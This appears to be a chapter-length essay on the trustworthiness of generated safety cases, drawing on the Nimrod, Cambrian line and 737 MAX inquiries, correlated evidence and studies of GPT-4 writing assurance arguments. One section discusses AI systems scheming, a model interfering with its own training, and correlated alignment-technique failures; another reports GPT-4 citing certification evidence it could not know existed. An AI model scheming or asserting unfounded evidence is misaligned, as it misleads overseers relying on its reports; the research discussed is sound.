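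A design model might have done better than a hazard table if it recorded where everything was. A rule that flags any compartment with both fuel couplings and a surface hot enough to ignite fuel would have caught this one. But someone would have had to think of the rule and model a 1960s aircraft from old drawings. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases for old military aircraft describe the aircraft as they were designed and ignore wear and maintenance. A model built from the drawings would have the same fault.

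A language model given those drawings might well have flagged fuel near a hot pipe without a rule telling it to. If the project team had instead given it the classification and asked for a justification, it could just as easily have written that justification.

### Missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

Much of what went wrong on the Nimrod was neglect. A railway failure in Wales is more relevant to generated arguments, because the engineers there had documented requirements, a hazard log, tests linked to requirements and an assessor who asked a good question, but none of this stopped the flaw.

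The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes how four trains ran along the line without its temporary speed restrictions on the morning of 20 October 2017. One went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, where the lower speed was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming. No accident resulted.

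The line has no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary restrictions into a separate system called GEST. The radio block centre kept these restrictions in memory that a restart would erase, and it restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year. After each restart, three things were supposed to happen:

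1. GEST sends the radio block centre its stored copy of the restrictions.
2. The radio block centre reports which restrictions it now holds, and GEST shows them on the signallers' screen.
3. The signallers compare the screen with a printed list and, if the two match, allow trains to run.

Speed data had to meet the highest of four levels of safety integrity, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to the second-lowest. The signallers' check was meant to make up the difference, but this could work only if the screen showed what the radio block centre held.

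On the night of 19 October, the single part of the GEST software that handled both the upload and the feedback failed, probably because of a corrupted database. GEST sent no restrictions to the radio block centre, but the screen still showed the ones from before the restart, with green flags marking them as in force, so it matched the printed list.

Nobody had written down that the upload and the feedback needed separate paths. The hazard log did contain a requirement that the screen always agree with the radio block centre, and the project's documents traced it to a test. In GSN the link would look like this:

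- **Goal:** The restrictions on the signallers' screen always agree with those in the radio block centre.
  - **Solution:** Validation test 27.

The investigators read test 27 and found no testing in it that would give assurance of agreement, and nothing to ensure that signallers would get an alert if the software failed. A generator would have linked the requirement to this test and counted the goal as developed. A check that every requirement has a test would also have passed, so someone had to read the test and compare it with the requirement to find the gap.

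A generator could have caught a smaller gap. The engineers derived software requirements from system requirements, but one of the three relevant system requirements, that the screen update continually from the radio block centre's messages, had no software counterpart. A traceability check finds such gaps in seconds. However, the programmers built in a single point of failure even though the counterparts of the other two already required an up-to-date display, so another such requirement would probably not have stopped them.

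In its safety justification for GEST, Ansaldo STS also argued that the Cambrian version was a modification of a product for a French high-speed line, that the French product met its safety requirements, and that the modifications kept it safe. The company did not mention that the French design was unfinished. Engineers later changed that design to keep temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart. They did this so that track maintenance staff would not have to check the restrictions, and it happened to remove the weakness. Neither Network Rail, which owns the Welsh line, nor the independent assessor knew about the change.

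Automatic consistency checks might have helped most here. If the Cambrian argument had included a live link to the French design, the change would have triggered a warning that the two products now stored restrictions differently. But an engineer could have cleared the warning on the grounds that the signallers checked the screen. Ansaldo STS gave the investigators that reason for not considering the same change necessary in Wales, but it was false, and the whole arrangement relied on it.

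The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, did much better than QinetiQ. It raised a comment in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the correct French version. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case, since the French client had not required one, and sent the client's review of a document about the entire French system. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the comment before the French system entered service. Software that kept the comment open until the requested report arrived would have been an improvement, because the report didn't exist.

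The investigators concluded that a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo STS, told them that nobody could have prepared one because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch recommended that Network Rail document which safety justifications it expects from each supplier and how suppliers should make evidence traceable. Network Rail has since reported doing so. Better traceability would help a reviewer find test 27 faster, but the reviewer would still have to read it.

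### Thick documents and shallow audits

Haddon-Cave found that many military safety cases had become paperwork. Consultants charged large sums to write long documents, which they called "bumpf", about aircraft they might never have seen. In some firms, secretaries prepared the documents. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had little say. None of the personnel at the Nimrod's home base helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

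According to Haddon-Cave, such safety cases tended to conclude that the aircraft was safe, which was the answer the customer or designer wanted. A process that always gives that answer has a trust ratio of 1, whether a person or a machine writes the safety case.

Lord Cullen heard similar evidence in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which two trains collided in London and 31 people died. An assistant chief inspector of railways testified that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

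This is the one failure of these that generators would make easier. A long document in the expected format used to cost at least a consultant's fee, and a language model can now produce one for almost nothing, following whatever template the auditors check. A rule-based generator is less dangerous in this respect, because it can't write about a hazard that isn't in its tables. But one of its argument patterns could still contain, word for word, the kind of claim that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, warns about in an article that Haddon-Cave recommends. Kelly's example is a diagram with the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log, when the real situation is not so straightforward.

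Automation could also free up time. If it saved the engineers a month of drawing diagrams, they could spend that month with ground crews, asking where the fuel leaks. But the tools wouldn't ensure that they did, and a manager with a savings target might cut the month from the schedule instead.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and calls them invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and writing them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, wanted the top claim to be that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and the document to show where more work was needed. A generator could easily follow that advice about wording, but the value of writing in-house lies in who does the thinking. The Military Aviation Authority's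 *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on air safety cases, now uses the Nimrod to teach common pitfalls.

### Leveson's objection and the name "confirmation bias"

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks carelessness doesn't fully explain the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

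The reader of a safety case may pick up the same bias. Andrew Rae summarised this part of the argument in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers that took its title from a newspaper article. On this view, regulators fall into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries.

Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, rather than safe. Engineers trying to show that a Nimrod could catch fire would have looked for places where fuel could meet heat, and the compartment with the duct was one. Hawkins applies the same idea to writing the safety case, by searching for defeaters. Hawkins also expects better processes to improve safety cases more than new notations and tools would, which is a useful caution for anyone building a generator.

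Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, also claimed that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select what the regulator sees. That seems too strong. The Nimrod safety case was compulsory from 2002, yet the people working on it treated it as a box-ticking exercise. A mandatory hazard analysis can leave H73 open just as a safety case can.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, accepts that there is a problem but objects to calling it confirmation bias. He defines the term narrowly: someone believes a thing, acts as if it were true, experiences the world as if it were true, and believes it more strongly for that reason alone. His example is a local vicar who, when late for the Sunday service, often races downhill to church on a child's bicycle with poor brakes, along a street where drivers speed. The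 vicar has never collided with a car, and so keeps doing it.

Ladkin also worries that an official may face a safety case with hundreds of pages of mixed considerations, understand perhaps half of them, and accept the conclusion because honest and dedicated people obviously put a huge amount of work into the case. Ladkin thinks this bias deserves its own name.

Both biases were present in the Nimrod case. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway fits Ladkin's narrow definition almost exactly, since the RAF already believed the Nimrod was safe and became more confident as it kept returning safely. But QinetiQ signed off reports it hadn't read, so it wasn't weighing evidence selectively. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A search for ways the aircraft could catch fire might have corrected the complacency, but it wouldn't have stopped an adviser from approving reports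 without reading them.

Generated arguments should also affect the two biases differently. A generator that builds only supporting arguments is fully subject to the problem Leveson described, and a model will argue for safety if an engineer asks it to. Deference to hard work should decline, though, because the length of a generated document doesn't show that anyone worked on it. Only experiments can settle whether readers actually adjust their trust in this way.

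Ladkin also replied to Leveson by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf didn't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades". The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes have since made that example less reassuring. One of the objections listed in *NYTimes* holds whatever the bias is called, namely that safety cases are no substitute for competent review and increase the need for strong adversarial review.

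### Good safety cases and quiet failures

Inquiries start from an accident or a near miss, so investigators seldom examine a bad safety case for a system that stayed safe, or a good one that prevented an accident. Inquiries alone therefore cannot show how much the quality of a safety case matters.

Two hypothetical industries each have 1,000 systems and ten accidents. In each industry, nine of the accidents involve a system with a bad safety case.

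| | Systems with bad safety cases | Accident rate with a bad case | Accident rate with a good case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 900 | 1% | 1% |
| Industry B | 100 | 9% | 0.11% |

The ten inquiry reports could be identical in industries A and B, even if safety case quality matters only in B. There, a system with a bad safety case is 81 times as likely to have an accident as one with a good case, while in A the quality of the case makes no difference to the accident rate.

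Investigators also know which hazard to look for. H73 was one of many open hazards, and its importance is much easier to see after a fire. An inquiry provides good evidence of what people did, such as signing a report without reading it, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Wilkinson's related complaint, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, is that Leveson gives much more space to the Nimrod than to researchers who have found benefits in safety cases. Wilkinson accepts that the evidence on effectiveness lacks rigour, and points out that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

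Counting errors in ordinary safety cases would avoid some of this selection. Greenwell and colleagues took a step towards this in 2006 with a taxonomy of fallacies that drew partly on a survey of real safety arguments. But fallacies are a poor measure of danger. The claim that H73 was tolerable involved a wrong judgement about the aircraft, and an argument built on it could still have been free of fallacies. It is also possible for a safe system to have a safety argument with several fallacies.

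Habli and colleagues consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases. They think the useful question is whether requiring safety cases works better than the alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry, since money spent on an argument can't be spent on other safety work. They found very little research that could answer it. Few safety cases are public, companies often can't share data, and managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice.

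Generators may reduce the last of these obstacles. A team that already has a hand-written safety case could generate a second one for the same system at little extra cost and give the two to separate groups of reviewers. Accidents are too rare to show which is better, so researchers would have to plant known errors, such as a fire hazard wrongly labelled "tolerable" or a test that doesn't check the requirement it is cited for, and count how many each group finds.

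## When the argument and its evidence rest on the same assumptions

A careful reader could have found the flaw in the Cambrian documents by comparing the requirement with test 27. Such comparisons reveal much less when every document comes from one design model, because the documents will agree even where the model is wrong. Generated arguments often have this problem, because once a team has a good model, it can easily derive the fault tree and the tests from it as well as the argument.

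Critics tend to call the result circular. That word covers three different faults, which need different remedies.

### Three faults in one pump

Suppose the engineers of a drug pump write a design model that assumes the drug flows only when the motor turns. The assumption is false, because gravity can pull the drug through while the motor is off if the bag hangs above the patient and the tube sits badly in its clamp. Software then uses the model to generate a fault tree (a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it), a set of tests and the assurance argument.

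An argument may assume its own conclusion. For example, a generated argument might support the claim that a pump model is accurate with a simulation that runs on that model. The simulation is evidence about the real pump only if the model is accurate. This circularity is hard to spot in a GSN diagram because the diagram branches downwards with no visible link back to the top, while the conclusion can reappear near the bottom, in different words, as an assumption or an item of context.

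Evidence may also come out the same whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a technician runs the generated tests on a real pump, and the tests measure how far the motor turns. They don't assume the conclusion, and they could fail, for instance if the motor overran. But they would pass whether or not gravity can empty the bag, so their trust ratio on that question is 1.

Finally, several pieces of evidence may share an assumption. The fault tree shows that the motor can overrun only if two parts fail at once. The tests show that the motor turns as commanded, and a proof shows that the software never commands too many turns. Each is real evidence, but all three assume that the drug flows only when the motor turns. If that assumption is false, none of them rules out an overdose, so it is a mistake to count them as three independent reasons to believe that the patient won't get one.

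An argument that assumes its conclusion needs independent support. A test that would pass whether or not the claim is true needs to be replaced with one that could fail, such as weighing the drug delivered. Evidence that shares an assumption with the argument can stay in the safety case, but it deserves less weight than it seems to, and the reduction can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Three analyses of the same model

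Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 systems are unsafe. Three analyses each pass every safe system, and each misses the fault in an unsafe one 10% of the time. If the analyses miss faults independently, 100 unsafe systems pass the first analysis, 10 of those pass the second, and one passes the third. The 9,000 safe systems also pass all three, so a system with three passes has a 1 in 9,001 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.011%.

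Now suppose that 20% of possible faults lie outside the model that all three analyses use. The 200 systems with those faults will always pass all three analyses, and about one of the other 800 unsafe systems will too. Of the 9,201 systems that pass, 201 are therefore unsafe, or about 2.2%, nearly 200 times the earlier figure.

| Analyses passed | Chance the system is unsafe, if misses are independent | Chance if 20% of faults lie outside the shared model |
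|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Two | 0.11% | 2.26% |
| Three | 0.011% | 2.18% |
| Ten | About one in 90 billion | 2.17% |
| Three, plus one outside check that misses half of all faults | 0.006% | 1.1% |

After the first two, further analyses of the same model reduce the risk by almost nothing. The limit is the same as for a perfect generator: if a fifth of unsafe systems have flaws that are missing from the model, the trust ratio cannot exceed 5. The outside check in the last row misses half of all faults, but it halves the remaining risk because it can catch faults that the model leaves out. A single analysis of the model plus that check would leave a 1.5% chance that the system is unsafe, which is lower than any number of analyses of the model alone could achieve.

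The team might not notice the problem even if it tested its analyses. If it planted faults in the model and counted how many each analysis missed, it would get a miss rate of 10% every time, because the test would leave out faults that the model doesn't cover. The true miss rate for one analysis is 28%. Planting faults is still a good way to compare reviewers or tools, but the team has to plant some of them in the pump itself.

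### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers have long tried to guard against a bad assumption by supporting one claim in two different ways, which they call a two-legged argument. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument for the software that shuts down the reactor. A British defence standard suggested a logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other.

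There was little theory to show how much a second leg is worth until Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, made a start on one. A later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), begins with a single leg of testing. If a protection system handles 4,603 demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. This holds only if the tests represent real use and the demands are independent. To be cautious, Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, which gives

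doubt in the claim ≤ a × (1 − p) + p

where *a* is the doubt that would remain if the assumptions were true, and *p* is the chance that they are false. If both are 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice what the test seemed to leave. A longer test reduces *a* but not *p*. An engineer who is only 90% sure of the assumptions can therefore never justify more than 90% confidence this way, however long the test runs.

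A second leg helps if its assumptions might hold when those of the first do not. For two similar legs, *p* gives way to *r*, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. With *a* and *p* both at 10%, the results are:

| Argument | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | – | 81% |
| Two legs | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two legs | 5% | 85.5% |
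| Two legs | 10% | 81% |

In the last row, the two sets of assumptions are always true or false together, so the second leg adds nothing. The figures in the other rows are deliberately conservative because they are calculated as if two valid legs were no better than one. Combining a proof with testing can give much higher confidence. If the two sets of assumptions are independent and each has a 10% chance of being false, confidence rises to 98.1%, compared with 90% from the proof alone and 81% from the testing alone.

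Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is realistic. Engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use understand the system less well than they thought, so they should also worry about their specification. Even physicists around the world were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light. Engineers can try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but they will probably have to make weaker assumptions and so collect more evidence.

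Deriving both legs, the tests and the proof, from one design model does the opposite. Their assumptions may then come from the same line of the same file, which puts the argument in the last row of the table.

### When a second leg lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of an argument with a testing leg and a proof leg. The testing leg depends on an oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. The proof leg depends on the specification the software must match. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and an expert who doubts one will probably doubt the other.

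In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and the two together leave 4.5%. In another, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and the system then passes both the proof and 4,602 tests. When the specification is wrong, the oracle may be wrong too. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right in that situation, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if it is always wrong. A generator that takes both the specification and the expected test results from one design model is very close to the case where the oracle is always wrong.

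A second leg can add almost nothing even when it is informative on its own. In a third example, successful testing raises the expert's confidence from 59% to 71% if there is no proof. But if the expert has already seen a successful proof, the same tests raise it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

Stranger still, good news can make things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
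| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The proof and the tests each raise confidence on their own, but an expert who has seen the tests becomes less confident after seeing the proof. This expert thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the system is perfect, and an imperfect system almost never passes a proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system passes against an incorrect one. A successful proof therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, so the tests lose much of their value.

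This can happen only when the expert's doubts about the two legs are closely linked and a pass is much more likely if something is wrong with the specification. Littlewood and Wright chose the numbers by searching for odd cases, and they concede that some look unrealistic. They also found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence. The example therefore shows only what is possible, and most second legs probably help.

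Still, it undermines an analogy that makes two-legged arguments attractive. A protection system with two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor, is never less reliable at doing so than its better channel alone, but an argument with two legs has no such guarantee. Littlewood and Wright were surprised by the behaviour of a model with only six variables, and they warn against trusting numbers from such models without understanding them. Their warning applies even more to a tool that prints a confidence score for a generated argument with hundreds of nodes.

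### One shared model or a separate safety model

Engineers disagree about whether safety analysis should use the same model as the design. The main argument for sharing a model is consistency, because a safety team with its own model may go on analysing a valve that the designers removed last month. A shared model also makes it easy to trace how one failure spreads through several systems.

Those who prefer a separate model want somebody to ask the basic questions again. An engineer who starts from the patient and asks what could push a drug into a vein has a reasonable chance of thinking of gravity, and a much better one than an engineer who starts from a model in which only the motor moves the drug. The team can then investigate wherever the two models disagree.

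The accident record gives some support to the second camp. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system meets its safety requirements. It attributes all the relevant failures to requirements validation, which establishes that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A shared model helps mostly with verification. But aviation may do so well at verification because it spends so much on it, and the old errors could return if teams let their models diverge.

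The earlier arithmetic suggests what a separate model might be worth. Suppose a system passes two analyses from two models, each of which leaves out 20% of possible faults:

- If both models leave out the same faults, the chance that the system is unsafe is 2.3%.
- If half of what one leaves out is also missing from the other, it is 1.4%.
- If the omissions are unrelated, it is 0.9%.

These figures leave out the time spent on false alarms. Two models will also disagree about names, units and version numbers, and somebody has to sort through all the disagreements to find the ones that matter.

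The most sensible compromise is probably for the teams to share a list of parts, connections and versions, which software can keep up to date, but to write separate accounts of what can go wrong and what might happen outside the system. The safety team would need its own sources for its account, such as nurses and incident reports, because a model copied from the design documents would have the same omissions.

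### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much can depend on one assumption. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. A system called MCAS responded by repeatedly adjusting the tail to push the nose down.

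A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, lists four assumptions behind Boeing's assessment of what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, that they would need no exceptional skill or strength, that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and that they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. On this basis Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

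Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail, without the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, the crews had to diagnose several problems at once. The tests could therefore have gone just as well even if pilots could not cope with the real failure.

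According to the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, a hazard classified as "major" did not require a fault tree or an analysis of what would happen if each part failed. KNKT concluded that the part-by-part analysis could have identified the danger of a single failure in MCAS. The classification also did not require a second sensor, and Boeing let MCAS rely on a single one. The assumption about pilots therefore removed the need for an analysis that could have shown when that assumption would fail.

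The two reports differ on whether Boeing's simulations covered the full movement MCAS could command. Boeing told the NTSB that they had, but KNKT found that they never had. The reports agree that nobody had evaluated the combined effect of the alerts. The assumption was partly right. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same sensor fault in the same aircraft, eventually switched off the automatic adjustment and landed safely. But the safety assessment depended on pilots responding correctly and quickly every time.

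It was hard for reviewers to object, because the assumptions came from official guidance and both Boeing and the regulator used them. In 2014, after battery fires on the Boeing 787, the NTSB had already found that manufacturers had too little guidance on how to justify key assumptions. The House Transportation Committee's report on the 737 MAX concluded that the same problem had recurred. The NTSB has since asked the regulator to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

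People made this mistake without a generator. A rule-based tool would have reproduced it, just as it would have reproduced the "tolerable" rating on the Nimrod. However, a shared model of the aircraft might have exposed the gap in the simulator tests. If the model recorded everything that used the sensor's readings, software could have listed the alerts that would accompany a false MCAS activation, though it could not have predicted how a frightened crew would react to them.

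### Ten papers with one theory behind them

Pieces of evidence about an AI system can also fail together when they rest on the same assumption. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine that an AI system has written ten research papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But they might all assume the "persona selection model", which is roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading, even though each is correct given its stated uncertainty.

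Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but the numbers for the three analyses fit their case almost exactly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successor is scheming, and each paper would miss it half the time. Ten independent papers would all miss it about once in a thousand times, the same rate as three independent analyses that each miss 10% of faults. The chance of scheming after ten reassuring papers is then about 0.011%. If there is also a 20% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and all ten would then be reassuring whether or not the successor is scheming, the chance of scheming is about 2.2%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change that.

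Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. AI systems that write research may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and research programmes share methods and concepts. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internals. But a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem related, so checking them in pairs isn't enough. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once.

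Safety measures can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis was theoretical, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others, just as the poor outside check was more useful than another analysis of the same model.

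It is harder to say what a safety assessment should do about this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that networks of probabilities, like those Littlewood and Wright used, could map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. That would at least make the shared theory visible. But six variables were enough to surprise two specialists, so a network covering hundreds of papers is unlikely to produce a figure anyone should rely on. Using only a few key papers would simplify the task, but if an AI system selects them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

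The theory is also much harder to check than the pump's model. An engineer who doubts that model can weigh the drug the pump delivers, but researchers can't safely give a possibly scheming system a real chance to do serious harm, so their outside checks are also indirect. The best available substitute is probably evidence that would still be informative if the theory were false.

### Finding the circle and breaking it

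Some signs of these faults are visible to a reviewer who knows where to look:

- The claim that a model is accurate cites a result that somebody calculated with the model.
- The design model supplies both a test and its expected result.
- Nobody can name a realistic flaw that would have made the test fail.
- A test imitates the effect of a failure without its cause, as Boeing's simulator tests did.
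- The only support for an assumption is that a standard allows it or that everyone in the industry makes it.
- The team has never had to correct the model after a measurement.

The last sign is weaker than the others, since the model could just be good. But if a model of a complicated machine has never needed correcting, it probably hasn't been tested against many hard measurements.

The remedy is a separate argument for the model's validity, with evidence that doesn't come from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a model has to be valid for the task it is used for, so the claim should be a narrow one. For overdoses from the pump, the argument might look like this:

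- **Goal:** The design model covers the ways in which the pump could deliver too much drug.
  - **Context:** Use on hospital wards, with the approved bags and tubes.
  - **Strategy:** Compare the model with sources that do not depend on it.
    - **Goal:** The pump delivers the amount that the model predicts.
      - **Solution:** Weighing tests, including some with the bag raised and the tube loose.
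    - **Goal:** The model can reproduce past overdoses.
      - **Solution:** Comparison with incident reports from similar pumps.
    - **Goal:** People who did not build the model have looked for missing causes.
      - **Solution:** Record of a review by nurses and repair technicians.

The comparison with incident reports also gives a rough estimate of how much the model leaves out. If the model can reproduce 40 of 50 past overdoses, about a fifth of the known causes lie outside it, which is the figure in the three-analyses calculation. The estimate may be too low for a new design, because nobody has yet reported the faults unique to it. Once the engineers add the missing causes, they need new reports, not the same 50, to measure the improved model.

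This argument also rests on assumptions, such as that the scales are accurate and that hospitals report overdoses. The extra argument is worth having because its assumptions differ from those in the model.

Hand-written safety cases need the same treatment. People used the conclusion that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" as a premise, and no software was involved. But generation removes some accidental protection. When different people write the fault tree, the tests and the argument by hand, they misunderstand the system in different ways, and the contradictions between their documents sometimes start a useful conversation. A generator removes those contradictions along with the clerical errors. Language models that write both the tests and the argument may also remove them, even without a shared design model, if they overlook the same problems.

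Generating the argument by machine also makes shared assumptions easier to trace. In a hand-written case, nobody may know which pages depend on the assumption that the drug flows only when the motor turns. If a generator records where each claim and test came from, a reviewer can delete that assumption from the model and see what support remains. For the pump, the fault tree, the proof and the tests generated from the model would no longer count as evidence against an overdose, leaving only the weighing tests, the incident reports and the nurses' review.

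## Comparisons of language-model-written arguments with human-written ones

A rule-based generator can record where each claim came from, because it copies the claim from a table or a design model. A language model composes its claims, so nobody can trace one to a source unless the model cites that source.

Researchers have mostly tested language-model-written assurance arguments by asking a model to write a safety case for a system that already has a human-written one, then measuring how closely the two agree. Even the models of 2023 and 2024 could produce text resembling a small published safety case, especially if the prompt contained most of the facts. This resemblance is weak evidence that the arguments deserve trust, because a text can resemble a good safety case without being one.

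### From plain prompts to agents

In a plain prompt, an engineer names the system and asks for a safety case in GSN. Any specific detail in the answer must come from the prompt or the model's training data.

A more elaborate prompt includes an argument pattern, rewritten as formal statements that a language model can follow. A simplified pattern for the drug pump might look like this:

- Goal (G1, "{System} is safe for use on patients")
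- Strategy (S1, "Argue over every hazard")
- Goal (G2, "{Hazard} is under control")
- SupportedBy (G1, S1)
- HasMultiplicity (S1, G2, "1 of *")

The last line allows any number of goals like G2 beneath the strategy. A rule-based tool would make one copy of G2 for each hazard in a table. A language model instead generates the copies from an ordinary description of the pump, determining both their wording and their number. This method is attractive because it works for projects without a formal design model.

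The newest method uses an agent, a language model that can run searches before it writes. The agent starts with a requirement and a short product description, searches the company's files, and refines its queries based on the results. It then writes the argument, citing a file for each piece of evidence where it can. A reviewer can open a cited file, which is a big advantage over evidence that is only a plausible name.

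### Safety cases for a machine GPT-4 knew nothing about

*GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues, 2023) tested plain prompting. The researchers began by asking 19 questions about GSN and gave GPT-4 an A, although it got the shapes for assumptions and justifications wrong.

They then had it write 32 safety cases for two systems that have small published ones. The published case for the first, an X-ray machine similar to an airport scanner, has nine elements. The one for the second, a component that judges road conditions from tyre noise, has 14. Some prompts described the system, some explained GSN, some did both and some did neither.

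Three raters compared the results with the published cases on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The averages were 3.4 for the X-ray machine and 3.0 for the tyre-noise component, or "moderately correct". A program that compares the meaning of texts scored the results more favourably, at 0.87 and 0.89 out of 1 for similarity. For the tyre-noise component, the highest similarity score (0.90) went to the output of the most basic prompt, which the raters liked least.

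One of the X-ray cases shows why resemblance to a human-written case is a poor guide to trust. The prompt explained GSN but gave no information about the machine. GPT-4 added a goal that the published case lacks: that the machine complies with all relevant standards and regulations. It cited "compliance certification documents" and training records as evidence. Sivakumar and colleagues present this as a valid addition that a human writer might have missed. On average, the raters judged the X-ray cases from this kind of prompt to be close to "mostly reasonable".

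But GPT-4 couldn't have known whether anyone had certified the machine. The prompt contained no facts about the machine, so GPT-4 was equally likely to write this argument whether the machine was safe or exposed people to dangerous radiation. The trust ratio is therefore exactly 1, however reasonable the text. A reviewer who asked to see the certificates would get evidence only from the certificates themselves.

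### Patterns and borrowed facts

Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo formalised patterns. They used one published case as a worked example and tested the models on four other systems. With plain prompts, the typical similarity to the human-written cases was between 0.04 and 0.23. With a pattern, the example and information about the system, GPT-4o did much better:

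| System | Pattern only | Pattern, example and system information |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Infusion pump | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Instant-messaging server | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a finished argument repeats much of its pattern's wording and a model can score well by copying the pattern and inserting the system's name. The researchers had filled in the top of the human-written drone case the same way, because it was missing from the published version.

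For the infusion pump, information about the system accounted for most of the difference. That information came from the paper that describes the human-written case, so GPT-4o was partly reassembling an existing argument. This is useful, but much easier than finding out what could go wrong with a pump.

Similarity scores can fail to capture differences between arguments like those in the underwater vehicle example. The pattern allowed any number of copies of one goal. The human-written case had three copies, but its writers developed only one and marked the other two "undeveloped", perhaps to save space in a paper. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo produced a single copy, while GPT-4o produced and developed all three. GPT-4o's argument had 42 elements, compared with 24 in the human-written case.

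GPT-4o's two extra branches would lower a similarity score whether they made its argument better or worse than the human one. The argument was better if GPT-4o had good evidence for them, but much worse if it made the support up, because it then gave false assurance where the human argument left a visible gap.

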